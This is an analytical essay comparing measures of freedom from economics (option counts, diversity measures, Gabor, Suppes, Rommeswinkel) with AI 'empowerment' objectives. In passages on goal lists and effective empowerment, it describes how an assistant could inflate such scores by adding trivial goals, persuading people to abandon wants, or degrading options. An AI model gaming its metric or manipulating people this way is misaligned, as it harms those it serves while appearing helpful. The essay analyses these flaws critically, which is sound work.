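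Thorstad also denies that reassigning an agent's values tells us how agents are likely to behave. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make it more likely. Thorstad is objecting to the inference from these theorems to human disempowerment, but his point also applies to measuring freedom, because treating all reassignments alike is itself an assumption about what people might want.

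### Keeping options open while pursuing a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the empowerment formula and add a condition. They find the largest mutual information between actions and later states, but consider only ways of acting whose average value for a given goal reaches a chosen threshold:

max I(Aʰ; Sₜ₊ₕ) subject to E[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄

Aʰ is a sequence of h actions, and Q is the expected total reward from carrying out that sequence and then acting optimally. A modified Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates the result. The method is meant to let an agent pursue a goal while keeping some options open in case the goal changes. Comparing the result with ordinary empowerment shows how much flexibility the agent gives up by committing to the goal.

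Suppose the train is worth 10, a good bus 6, and a bus with no brakes 0, and all three always come when requested.

| Required average value | Train and good bus | With the dangerous bus added | Credit for the dangerous bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1 bit | 1.24 bits | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.81 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The condition reduces the credit for the dangerous bus, and a stricter threshold reduces it further. But the credit disappears only when the threshold allows nothing except the train, and then the good bus gets no credit either. Computing the measure also requires the person's current goal, which an assistant often doesn't know.

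### Who writes the list of goals?

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This would avoid collecting data about any individual's goals. But they acknowledge that the resulting list can distort the measure, because some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader.

Suppose an assistant can keep either the train or the ferry running. If the list of goals has one for each, both choices score 0 bits. If it instead counts ten train seats as separate goals, any of which the traveller could have, keeping the train scores 3.32 bits and keeping the ferry still scores 0. This difference may arise unintentionally, from data that describe trains in more detail.

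Irrelevant detail can also lower the score. Suppose a traveller can reliably take a train or a bus, and it rains on half the days. If the goals become "train in the rain", "train in the dry" and the same for the bus, each has a capability of ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so power falls from 1 bit to 0, although the traveller can do everything they could before. Empowerment does not have this fault, because the weather cancels out. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, warns that goals consisting of single end states behave badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed. It suggests grouping end states into broader goals, so somebody has to choose the groups.

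Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper also considers removing this choice by making every possible continuation of events a goal, so that the list follows from the model of the world. In the switchboard example, however, this gives 9.19 bits for connecting the switches and 4.81 for opening the rooms, so the problem that goals were supposed to solve returns when people no longer choose them.

An assistant that can influence the list of goals can raise its score by adding easy ones. Suppose that a person has four possible goals and a 50% chance of attaining each, which gives a score of 0 bits. Raising every chance to 90% would take real work and bring the score to 1.70 bits. Instead adding ten goals that the person is certain to attain, such as leaving a lamp on, would bring it to 3.46 bits without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the capability measure can game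 its choice of goals in this general way. An assistant might do this without intending to, since one that keeps updating its model of the world could come to favour models in which people have many easy goals.

Weighting the goals by how likely people are to have them would stop the score from growing with the length of the list. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a compromise, in which the assistant starts out ignorant and gradually learns what people want. But weighting gives up neutrality, and adaptive preferences can then raise the score. Suppose a villager can always get the bus and never the train, and is equally likely to want either. The weighted sum is ½, so the score is −1 bit. If the villager gives up on the train, all the weight moves to the bus and the score rises to 0 bits. An assistant could produce the same rise by restoring the train or by persuading the villager to stop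 wanting it, and persuasion may be easier.

A list that the assistant cannot alter would prevent both tricks, but it would also give a good deal of influence to whoever wrote it. If every goal on the list concerned transport and shopping, an assistant could close the village church to make room for a bus depot, and the measure would record only an increase in the villagers' power.

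## When do two options count as different?

The length of a list of options, like that of a list of goals, depends on which items its author treats as different. Suppose a village whose only transport is a red bus gets either a train or a blue bus. Under the cardinality rule, either addition raises the count from 1 to 2, so the blue bus adds as much freedom as the train.

Not everyone sees this as a fault. As van Hees notes, Carter denies that the diversity of people's options affects how free they are. But Pattanaik and Xu thought this feature discredited their own rule, and economists have proposed several ways to take the similarity of options into account.

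### Ranges, groups, distances and attributes

Klemisch-Ahlert suggested ranking menus by their range. Each option has to be a point in some space, such as a line or a map. The range is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the options, and a larger range means more freedom. If the red bus is at 0 on a line, the blue bus at 1 and the train at 10, the range of the two buses has length 1, while the range of the red bus and the train has length 10. Adding the blue bus to the red bus and the train doesn't change the range, because the blue bus lies between them.

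The drawback is that options between the extremes never count. Van Hees applies the rule to freedom of speech, placing opinions on a left-right scale. A country that permits only the most extreme opinions on both sides then ties with one that permits every opinion, and ranks above one that bans only the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted the tie, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. That argument probably sounds plausible because governments that tolerate extremists usually tolerate moderates too. The same reasoning is much less plausible for a town that has a very slow service and a very fast one but nothing in between.

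Pattanaik and Xu's own fix, in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), needs only a list of which pairs of options are similar. We divide the menu into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in each group are similar to each other. The menu's score is the number of groups. The two buses form one group and the train another, so {train, red bus, blue bus} and {train, red bus} both score 2, while {red bus, blue bus} scores 1.

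*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) sets out the axioms behind this rule. One-option menus still tie. If all the options on a menu are similar to each other, a new option raises the menu's rank only if it differs from at least one of them. The paper replaces independence with a condition about adding groups of similar options. If menu A ranks at least as high as menu B, and group C at least as high as group D, then A with C added must rank at least as high as B with D added, but only when adding C increases the number of groups in A. Because this axiom refers to the number of groups, which is the measure the theorem is supposed to justify, the theorem supports counting groups less strongly than the 1990 theorem supported counting options.

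The rule also ignores degrees of similarity, so two options are either similar or not. If a tram is similar to a bus and to a train, but a bus and a train are not similar to each other, adding the tram to {bus, train} leaves the score at 2. If no two options are similar, the rule just counts the options. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

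Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, used degrees of difference, with a distance between each pair of options. He defined his measure recursively, which makes it hard to see how it behaves, but Bossert and colleagues found a step-by-step procedure that gives the same result:

1. Find the option with the closest neighbour on the menu. If several options tie, compare their next-closest neighbours, and so on.
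2. Write down the distance to its closest neighbour, then remove the option.
3. Repeat until one option is left, then add up the distances.

Suppose the buses are 1 apart and the train is 10 from each of them. The procedure removes one bus and records 1, then records 10 for the distance between the train and the remaining bus, so the full menu scores 11. The menu {train, red bus} scores 10, and {red bus, blue bus} scores 1. Adding the blue bus to a menu that contains only the red bus now raises the score by a tenth as much as adding the train does.

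This reduces the fault but does not remove it. A set of twelve buses in different colours, each at a distance of 1 from the others, scores 11, which is higher than the score for the set of the train and a bus.

Van Hees tried keeping the independence axiom and adjusting it for distance, where the distance from an option to a menu is the distance to the nearest option on that menu. His condition has two parts. If two menus tie, adding the same option to both favours the menu further from that option. If one menu is already ahead, it stays ahead unless the new option is closer to it than to the other menu.

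These conditions contradict each other if one-option menus tie. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. {1} and {4} tie, and a three-week holiday is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week away from both of these menus, so adding it means {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, because two weeks is further from four than from one. The three-week holiday is then one week away from both menus, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

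Van Hees found a similar contradiction when he measured the distance to the furthest option instead of the nearest. Weitzman's measure avoids the problem because one set can score higher than another but tie with it once the same option is added to both. For example, {1, 3} scores 2 and {3, 4} scores 1, but both score 3 once they include the two-week holiday.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, give each attribute a value and add up the values of all the attributes that at least one option on the menu has. Suppose being a train and being a bus are each worth 10, each colour is worth 1, and the train is green. Any single vehicle is worth 11. The two buses together are worth only 12, because "bus" counts once, while the train and the red bus together are worth 22.

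Attributes can capture differences between menus that the distances between pairs of options don't. Suppose one menu has a service that is fast and cheap, one that is cheap and comfortable, and one that is comfortable and fast. A second menu also has three services, all cheap, and one is also fast, one comfortable and one scenic. Any two services on the same menu share exactly one attribute, so a distance based on shared attributes is the same for every pair on both menus. But the first menu offers three attributes in total, and the second offers four.

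All these methods need someone to decide what counts as similar. Bossert and colleagues would leave this to "objective judgment or social norms" rather than to the person choosing. For instance, we could compare political parties by their policies on tax, education and defence. Basteck and Lojkine point out that Nehring and Puppe's attributes also come from outside the method, whereas Basteck and Lojkine's method derives its groups from people's possible preferences.

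Even the colour of a bus can matter to a traveller. If the red buses belong to a company whose drivers are on strike, a traveller who supports the strike may care more about the colour than about whether to go by road or rail.

### What empowerment merges

Empowerment needs no judgement about similarity. It merges two options only to the extent that their outcomes get mixed up.

Suppose a clerk always gets requests for the train right but swaps the red and blue buses with probability ε. Nobody who asks for a bus ends up on the train, or the other way round, so we can treat the train and the buses as two separate channels. If their capacities are C₁ and C₂, the capacity C of the whole is given by

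2^C = 2^C₁ + 2^C₂

In other words, the effective numbers of options add up. The reasoning is the same as for the reliable ferry, which raised the effective number by exactly 1, except that each channel now has its own capacity. If the traveller asks for a bus with probability q, the mutual information is at most

h(q) + (1 − q)C₁ + qC₂

This is largest when q is the buses' share of the total effective number, which gives the formula above.

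The train contributes 1, and the buses contribute 2 to the power 1 − h(ε):

| Chance of a swap | Contribution of the buses | Effective number of options | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The example appears in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory. The paper calculates the capacity of a channel with three symbols, one that always arrives intact and two that noise can swap.

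The next table compares the measures from the two literatures. The comparison is new and uses the made-up distances and attribute values from above.

| Measure | {red bus} | {red bus, blue bus} | {train, red bus} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Groups of similar options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of distances | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Value of attributes | 11 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
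| Effective number, perfect clerk | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective number, buses swapped one time in ten | 1 | 1.44 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Effective number, colour not recorded | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the clerk makes no mistakes, empowerment gives the same numbers as the plain count. The difference between red and blue is trivial, but empowerment counts it in full because it is perfectly visible.

Two options can be easy to confuse without being similar in ways that matter. Suppose another clerk always gets requests for the blue bus right, but tosses a coin between the train and the red bus when anyone asks for either. The effective number of options is 2 again. Empowerment now counts the train and the red bus as one option and the blue bus as another, even though the buses differ only in their paint. That is reasonable for a measure of control, because the traveller can't choose between the train and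 the red bus. But it does not address Pattanaik and Xu's complaint, which was about buses that travellers can tell apart.

### Who describes the states?

Colour doesn't affect empowerment if the state doesn't record it. The last row of the table then matches the row for groups of similar options, because whoever left out colour made the same judgement as an economist who lists the two buses as similar.

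Similarity doesn't perfectly match what a noiseless sensor fails to distinguish. A bus can be similar to a tram, and a tram to a train, without the bus being similar to the train. But if a noiseless sensor can't distinguish a bus from a tram, or a tram from a train, it can't distinguish a bus from a train either.

More detail can also raise the score. Suppose one village has a train, a bus and a ferry, each with one door, and another has only a bus with four doors. If the state records which door the traveller used, the first village has 1.58 bits of empowerment and the second has 2. Extra detail may add nothing, as with the weather, but it never lowers the score, because anyone who has the detailed record can work out the coarse one.

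The plain count has much the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether to list the four doors as four options. Empowerment moves this decision from the list of options to the description of the states, where it may be harder to notice.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated agents that choose their own level of detail. The agents had to work out how the properties of some flasks, such as temperature and weight, affected each other. Each property had a hidden value from 1 to 16. At every step, the agent changed one property and chose whether to read the effects in 2, 4 or 8 bins. The noise in each kind of reading varied between versions of the task. Agents that used ordinary empowerment to choose the level of detail preferred 8 bins in every version, even when the coarser readings were more reliable, because the empowerment score rose with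 the number of bins.

This hurt performance when 4 bins gave the most reliable readings. The researchers scored the agents from 0 to 1 on how accurately they identified the causal links in new tasks. Agents that used ordinary empowerment to choose both the level of detail and the property to change scored 0.12, while agents that made both choices at random scored 0.37. The first group scored poorly because of the level of detail it chose for describing the results. Agents that used ordinary empowerment only to choose which property to change, and another measure to choose the level of detail, scored 0.70.

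That other measure, which Dai and colleagues call representational empowerment, is the capacity of a channel from changes in an agent's model of the world to the models that could result. To exclude pointless variety, they merge models that let the agent achieve the same goals. If n changes lead to n different models and all of these are merged, the capacity falls from log n to 0. By the same reasoning, painting a bus would add nothing to the measure unless some goal depended on its colour.

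But this makes the result depend on the list of goals. In another experiment, a language model proposed the goals, and one of the test environments required the agent to put certain objects next to others. None of the training goals involved a relation between two objects, so nothing in training made the concept "next to" useful. Every method tested, including this one, succeeded less than 15% of the time in that environment.

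*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of sensor explicit by giving each agent a matrix C that picks out which parts of its future state count. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to C times that state. One experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the same way as their neighbours, and each agent's sensor recorded only its own heading. When the agents did not act to increase their empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and each agent had less and less control over its own heading. When each agent did act to increase its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

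Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach. Those agents stayed together and moved the same way. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. This seems likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different measures and different kinds of action. A better test would change only the matrix C.

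### Options without gaps between them

A bus passenger who can get off anywhere along a road has infinitely many options, so counting them can't distinguish a ten-kilometre road from a ten-metre one. The range can, but the procedure for adding up distances needs a finite menu.

Empowerment has the same difficulty as counting when there is no noise, so Jung and colleagues add a little noise to deterministic simulations.

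If the noise follows a bell curve, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + signal/noise)

This is the earlier formula for continuous systems, with only one direction. The signal is the largest variance allowed for the passenger's targets, and the noise is the variance of the error. If the targets can have a standard deviation of up to 1 km and the error has a standard deviation of 100 m, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. Empowerment is then 3.33 bits, or about 10 effective options. If the standard deviation of the error is only 10 m, there are about 100 effective options.

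The score is finite, but it depends on the size of the noise. This matters little when we compare two roads, because as long as the noise is small, doubling the spread of places the passenger can reach adds about 1 bit regardless of the noise. It matters much more when we compare people who can move in different numbers of directions.

Suppose a prisoner can walk around an exercise yard, with a standard deviation of 10 m in each of two directions. The effective numbers for the two directions multiply:

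| Standard deviation of the error | Passenger on the road (1 km) | Prisoner in the yard (10 m each way) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 | 2 |
| 1 m | 1,000 | 101 |
| 10 cm | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 1 cm | 100,000 | 1,000,001 |

The passenger has far more options than the prisoner if the state records positions to within about a metre, but only a tenth as many if it records them to within a centimetre. Neither person's situation has changed, and the theory has no rule for choosing the precision.

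### From information to distance

Noise of this kind makes empowerment sensitive to distance, but only up to a point. If the error is 100 m, a choice between two stops 10 m apart adds almost no empowerment, since the passenger could easily end up at either. A choice between stops 1 km apart adds almost exactly 1 bit. A choice between stops 100 km apart also adds about 1 bit, because stops 1 km apart are already almost perfectly distinguishable.

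Researchers ran into this limit when training agents to practise without any reward and build up a set of strategies, called skills, that they may need later. Many methods, including the one by Gregor and colleagues, maximise the mutual information between the skill an agent uses and the states it reaches. This quantity increases as skills become easier to distinguish, regardless of how different they are. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out that agents trained this way often learn simple, static behaviours and explore little of their surroundings.

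METRA replaces mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The measure compares the actual joint distribution of skills and states with the one they would have if they were unrelated. The distance between two states is the fewest steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. If travelling between the more distant pair of bus stops takes a hundred times as long, that pair scores about a hundred times as much as the nearer pair.

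The agent learns a map of its world in which states one step apart are at most one unit apart. Each skill is a direction on this map, and the agent gets a reward for moving in that direction. Park and colleagues tested the method on five simulated movement and manipulation tasks. They report that it was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move, learning from camera images alone.

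The move to distances may not explain this success. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) found that METRA was closer to the older methods than it seemed. The way it learns the map is approximately equivalent to maximising a lower bound on mutual information, and its reward amounts to another such bound plus a term that encourages exploration. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

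However, this does not show that mutual information was enough by itself, because Zheng and colleagues found that performance depended on the exploration term and on a particular way of representing states, in which a skill is still a direction on a learned map. Both groups were also asking which objective makes robots explore well, not which differences matter to a person's freedom.

Park and colleagues call the choice of distance critical. They chose travel time because it works even when the agent sees only images, where a small difference in pixels may mean a large difference in the world. For the traveller, it would give some odd results. If the red and blue buses leave an hour apart, someone who has just boarded one may need an hour to get onto the other, so the buses count as very different. But the foot of a cliff counts as close to the top, because the fall takes only a few seconds.

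## Should an option count if nobody chooses it?

A traveller who can take a reliable train or a reliable ferry has two options and 1 bit of empowerment, even if nobody has taken the ferry for years. Some measures of freedom would give this traveller a score of 0 because they are based on the choices people actually make. Economists and philosophers were working on such measures long before 2005, and one of them had already used entropy.

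### Freedom as the spread of people's choices

In the 1950s Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, and his brother André, an economist, proposed measuring freedom statistically. In *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom*, first published in 1954, Gabor and Gabor (1979) count an alternative only if some of the population choose it. In *The Concept of Statistical Freedom and its Application to Social Mobility*, Gabor (1955) gives the example of a restaurant where none of the diners order wine No. 27. He argues that if the restaurant had none of that wine, the diners were no less free. He accepts that some people would be annoyed to see the wine struck off the list, while others might think it poor and overpriced and be glad to see it go, but he thinks neither feeling has anything to do with freedom.

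Variety alone doesn't show that people are free, because circumstances can force them to vary. Suppose twenty people all buy newspaper A one morning. The next day A runs out after ten copies, and the other ten people have to take B. Their choices are now as varied as two newspapers allow, but Gabor says that their freedom is still zero. He therefore multiplies two numbers:

freedom = diversity × independence

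Diversity is 0 if everyone makes the same choice, and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/n if people spread evenly over n alternatives. Independence is 1 if some named factor, such as occupation, has no influence on the choices, and 0 if it predicts them perfectly. Gabor illustrates this with two imaginary student elections, each with two candidates:

| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
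| Arts students voting for candidate 1 | 33% | 47% |
| Science students voting for candidate 1 | 91% | 85% |
| Diversity | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Independence | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Freedom | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Votes were less evenly split in the second election, but they depended less on what the students were studying, so the measure rises. Gabor's formula doesn't use entropy, but entropy ranks the two elections in the same order. Once we know a student's subject, the remaining uncertainty about their vote is 0.65 bits in the first election and 0.78 bits in the second.

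The result depends on which factors we include. If ten businessmen buy newspaper A and ten manual workers buy newspaper B, the formula gives zero, even if both newspapers are plentiful and the workers simply like B. Gabor answers that a factor restricts freedom only if it is avoidable and the society concerned regards it as undesirable. This test requires a kind of judgement that a purely statistical measure might seem to avoid.

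In 1987, Suppes suggested an axiom that a person's freedom always grows when they gain options. Critics objected that options can be available on paper without offering any genuine diversity. In *The nature and measurement of freedom*, Suppes (1996) proposed a new measure, the entropy of the proportions in which people actually choose the alternatives. By this measure, the freest American presidential elections with a recorded popular vote were those of 1860 and 1912, at 1.87 bits each, when several candidates won large shares. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964, at 0.98 bits.

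The score for 1860 shows the problem with leaving out Gabor's second factor, as Suppes did. Millions of Americans were enslaved that year and could not vote, and voters in most of the South had no ballots for Abraham Lincoln. Entropy measures the spread of the votes cast, regardless of restrictions on who could vote or for whom. Gabor's formula would at least have lowered the score, because region and vote were strongly linked.

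Suppes considers the objection that a perfectly free election can end in a landslide. If 90% of voters choose the same candidate, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. He accepts that we could study the campaign instead, including the pressures on voters and each candidate's resources, but he expects the findings to agree with the election results in most cases. He is sceptical of a system that permits dissent but "produces almost no results to back it up". His scepticism is a good reason to treat a lopsided vote as evidence that something may be wrong, but a weaker one to treat it as a lack of freedom in itself.

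Ken Binmore raised a different problem, an election between two politically identical candidates. Suppes's solution is to merge candidates who share all the relevant properties, which takes the same kind of judgement as merging the red bus and the blue bus.

For markets, Suppes measures how unpredictable buyers' choices are from one purchase to the next. If half the buyers always go to one shop and half always go to another, sales at any one time have an entropy of 1 bit, but Suppes's measure is 0 because nobody switches. Suppes says bargain hunters obviously have more freedom than loyal customers. This seems wrong if the loyal customers could switch whenever they liked.

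### When one person's menu depends on another's choice

Another reason to look at behaviour is that opportunity sets are no longer clearly defined when people's choices affect one another. Rommeswinkel attributes this result to Pattanaik's *Some Non-welfaristic Issues in Welfare Economics* (1994).

In an example from Tadenuma and Xu's (2010) *The Walrasian Distribution of Opportunity Sets*, two people each own 5 units of bread and 3 of meat, and every unit costs the same, so each can afford any 8 units. The first can have 6 units of bread and 2 of meat if the second takes 4 of each. But if the second wants 7 units of bread, they need 13 in total and there are only 10. Requiring every combination of choices to be possible would in effect leave each person with a single fixed bundle, as under central planning.

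Bervoets describes a similar difficulty with a person who walks in a forest every weekend. A new law allows the neighbours to hunt there, so the walker can still go for a walk but may now be shot. Bervoets considers two ways of ranking such situations, both based on the walker's own preferences. One ranks them by the best outcome the walker could reach if the others made favourable choices, and the other by the best outcome the walker can guarantee.

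He leaves out what the neighbours are likely to do because, he argues, a change in their tastes shouldn't change how free the walker is if everyone's options stay the same. The drawback is that judging freedom by what the walker can guarantee makes a forest where the neighbours almost never hunt as bad as one where they hunt every day.

### Adding control to the value of outcomes

Rommeswinkel takes into account what other people are likely to do. He imagines a policy maker choosing between institutions without knowing who will end up in which role. The policy maker knows the rules and how likely people are to follow each *strategy* (a complete plan for every situation that might arise), but not how much people enjoy the outcomes.

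The policy maker's ranking has to be complete and transitive, and small changes in behaviour must not make it jump. The other four axioms are:

- *Outcome equivalence*: two institutions tie if people choose strategies with the same probabilities and these lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- *Lottery independence*: if nobody has any influence, the policy maker ranks institutions by the expected value of their outcomes.
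- *Strategy independence*: how much it matters that a person, and not chance, makes one choice doesn't depend on their other choices. If we learn that genes determine who dislikes bitter vegetables, how much this matters can't depend on whether genes also determine who smokes.
- *Subprocess monotonicity*: improving one part of an institution improves the whole, provided that the outcomes of that part don't overlap with the rest.

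The last condition needs its proviso. Suppose the policy maker thinks making a passenger stand is no worse than making the passenger sit. Replacing "sit" with "stand" would then seem harmless, but a passenger who could previously choose between sitting and standing would only be able to stand.

Rommeswinkel proves that a ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if it adds up, over all the people involved, a value of the form

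Σ p(x)v(x) + d × I(X;M)

This requires that enough differences between outcomes matter to the policy maker. The first term is the expected value of the person's outcomes, where v(x) is the value the policy maker gives to outcome x. The second, which Rommeswinkel calls the freedom term, is the mutual information between the person's strategy M and their outcome X, multiplied by a weight d. The theorem shows what form a concern for freedom must take for a policy maker who accepts the axioms, but it doesn't prove that anyone should have that concern, because d can be 0.

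If people fully control their own outcomes, the mutual information equals Suppes's entropy. If they also choose all their options equally often, it equals the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus as the cardinality rule does. A similar proviso applies to empowerment, which satisfies the independence axiom only when a new option's outcomes don't overlap with those of the others.

The outcome equivalence axiom gives unchosen options no weight. Rommeswinkel defends it by pointing out that a policy maker can't list everything people might have done. A passenger could in theory build her own vehicle, and it would be odd if the measure depended on whether someone remembered to include that option.

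### A seat on a bus in Montgomery

Rommeswinkel's main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. As he describes it, the law did not require any passenger to give up a seat to another, but drivers often made black passengers stand for white ones. In his simplified version, a passenger can walk to work or wait for the bus, and the driver can stop or drive past. Once on board, the passenger can give up her seat or refuse. If she refuses, the driver can obey the law or call the police, in which case she goes to jail and loses her job.

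On 1 December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat, and the driver called the police. If we count actions, she had two options, giving up the seat or refusing. But Rommeswinkel argues that passengers in her position had little freedom, since only a handful of women ever dared to refuse. His measure applies to the role of passenger, not to Parks herself.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that one black passenger in a thousand refuses to stand and the police always arrest her, while one white passenger in ten chooses to give up a seat. We can then compare the mutual information under this behaviour with the capacity, which is the maximum mutual information over all ways of behaving.

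| Passenger already on the bus | Mutual information in bits | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 1 |
| White | 0.47 | 1 |
| Race unknown, three in four are black | 0.048 | 1 |

The last row is well below 0.13 bits, the average of the other two. Nobody chooses their race, but it determines much of what happens to a passenger who follows a given plan, so the measure deducts its effect as it would that of any other chance event. Rommeswinkel regards this as an advantage, because discrimination itself then counts as a loss of freedom.

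Capacity is the same in every row because each passenger can bring about two distinguishable outcomes, and capacity doesn't depend on what they are. A black passenger can stand or be arrested, and a white passenger can stand or sit. A longer horizon would help separate these cases, since a person in jail can do very little.

However, the figures based on behaviour are sensitive to how often passengers make each choice. If no white passenger ever gave up a seat, the score for white passengers would be 0, below the score for black passengers. If refusals became ten times as common and the police still arrested everyone who refused, the score for black passengers would rise from 0.011 to 0.08 bits, even though drivers and police treated them no better.

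The term for the value of outcomes can correct this, though empowerment has no such term. Suppose the policy maker values standing at 0, sitting at 10 and arrest at −100, and no white passenger ever gives up a seat. The total is then 10 for a white passenger and −0.1 + 0.011d for a black passenger, so the white passenger is better off unless a bit of control is worth almost 900. But this result depends almost entirely on the policy maker's values, and the part of the formula that is supposed to measure freedom still assigns more of it to the black passenger.

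### Effective empowerment

Some AI researchers have also moved from capacity to behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment as the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the action the person takes at step t, Sₜ is the current state, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later steps and determines how far ahead S⁺ tends to be. Because the formula takes no maximum, the score depends on how the person and the assistant actually behave.

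One practical reason for this is that an assistant can observe what people do but not everything they might do. Myers and colleagues also want to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment is a lower bound on the average reward people get. But the proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, which means that someone is as likely to want to spend a night in a police cell as to take a train journey.

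Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that the effective empowerment of a single action is at most the entropy of that action. The score is therefore low when an observer can predict what a person will do next, even if the person has many alternatives. They apply this to programmers, who spend part of their time typing predictable code. An assistant can type that code for them and stop when they have a real decision to make.

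This makes sense for routine code, but people can also be predictable because they have made up their minds. A believer who goes to the same service every week scores 0, even if she has thought hard about the alternatives and could stop at any time.

### Heroes, fools and people who agree

The two approaches come apart even in the simplest case, a choice between two reliable services:

| Share of journeys by each service | Effective empowerment in bits | Capacity in bits |
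|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 1 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 1 |

If the second service is a bus with no brakes, the measure based on behaviour gives the better result in the last row. It gives the bus no credit because nobody takes it, and this doesn't require a list of reasonable preferences. Capacity gives a full bit to the dangerous bus, and also to an option that takes extraordinary courage, such as refusing to stand on a bus in Montgomery, even though very few people would choose either.

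If the second service is a good bus and everyone simply prefers the train, the same row is a reason to prefer capacity. The score based on behaviour would still be 0 if the council scrapped the bus or the police forced everyone onto the train. Because the score is the same whether people agree or are coerced, it is a poor safeguard against coercion. It also gives almost no protection to freedoms that few people use, such as the freedom to join an unpopular religion, and none to Ann's freedom to criticise a government she would never criticise.

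An assistant that tried to raise effective empowerment could also do so by making people's options worse. Suppose the train is worth 10 and the bus 6, and travellers take the train nine times in ten. If the assistant delayed the train until it was worth no more than the bus, travellers might split evenly between them, and effective empowerment would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Making the train so fast that everyone took it would lower effective empowerment to 0. Neither change would affect capacity, as long as both services still ran reliably.

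Rommeswinkel's extra term gives some protection here too. The total is 9.6 + 0.47d before the delay and 6 + d afterwards, so the delay is worthwhile only if d, the value of a bit of control, is more than about 6.8. But the axioms don't determine d, so someone has to choose it.

One compromise is to replace the actual proportions with hypothetical ones. Rommeswinkel notes that we can interpret the proportions in Suppes's measure as degrees of reasonability. A good bus that nobody happens to take could then count, and a bus with no brakes could count for almost nothing. But as with the rules based on reasonable preferences, somebody has to decide what is reasonable.

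The trouble in Montgomery was that black passengers could not keep their seats while white passengers could, more than that black passengers seldom refused to move. Neither capacity nor behaviour measures this difference directly, but a measure based on goals can. If the possible goals are to sit and to stand, Heitzig and Potham's proposed formula gives white passengers 1 bit of power and black passengers 0, whether or not anyone ever refuses. But if being arrested is added as a third goal, both groups score 1 bit again.

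## Is more choice better for someone who makes mistakes?

Gaining an option always raises the plain count and never lowers empowerment, so both measures rest on the assumption that people can cope with any set of options. But people give in to temptation, pick the wrong option by accident and misunderstand what an option will do.

### When a smaller menu is better

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. In the morning this person chooses between menus, for instance by picking a restaurant, and at lunchtime they choose a meal. Someone who would resist the craving ranks the menus like this, with ≻ meaning "is better than":

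{vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger}

The person eats the same meal from the first two menus, but the second is worse because resisting the hamburger is unpleasant. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the options in A. Here u is what an option is worth without temptation and v is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they pick. If all options are equally tempting, the formula reduces to the indirect utility rule.

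Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10, but a menu with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, the person gives in and chooses it, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

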